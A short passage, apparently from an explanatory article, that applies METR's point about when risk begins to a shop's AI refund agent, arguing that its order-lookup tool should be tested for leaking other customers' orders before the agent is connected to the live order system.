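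METR is concerned with far more powerful systems than a refund agent, and a thief would gain little from stealing the shop's prompt, but the point about timing still applies. The risk to customers' data begins when someone connects the agent to the live order system, even if only three employees are trying it out. The shop should test the lookup tool before then, and if the tool returns a stranger's order, the agent should stay disconnected, however small the planned trial.
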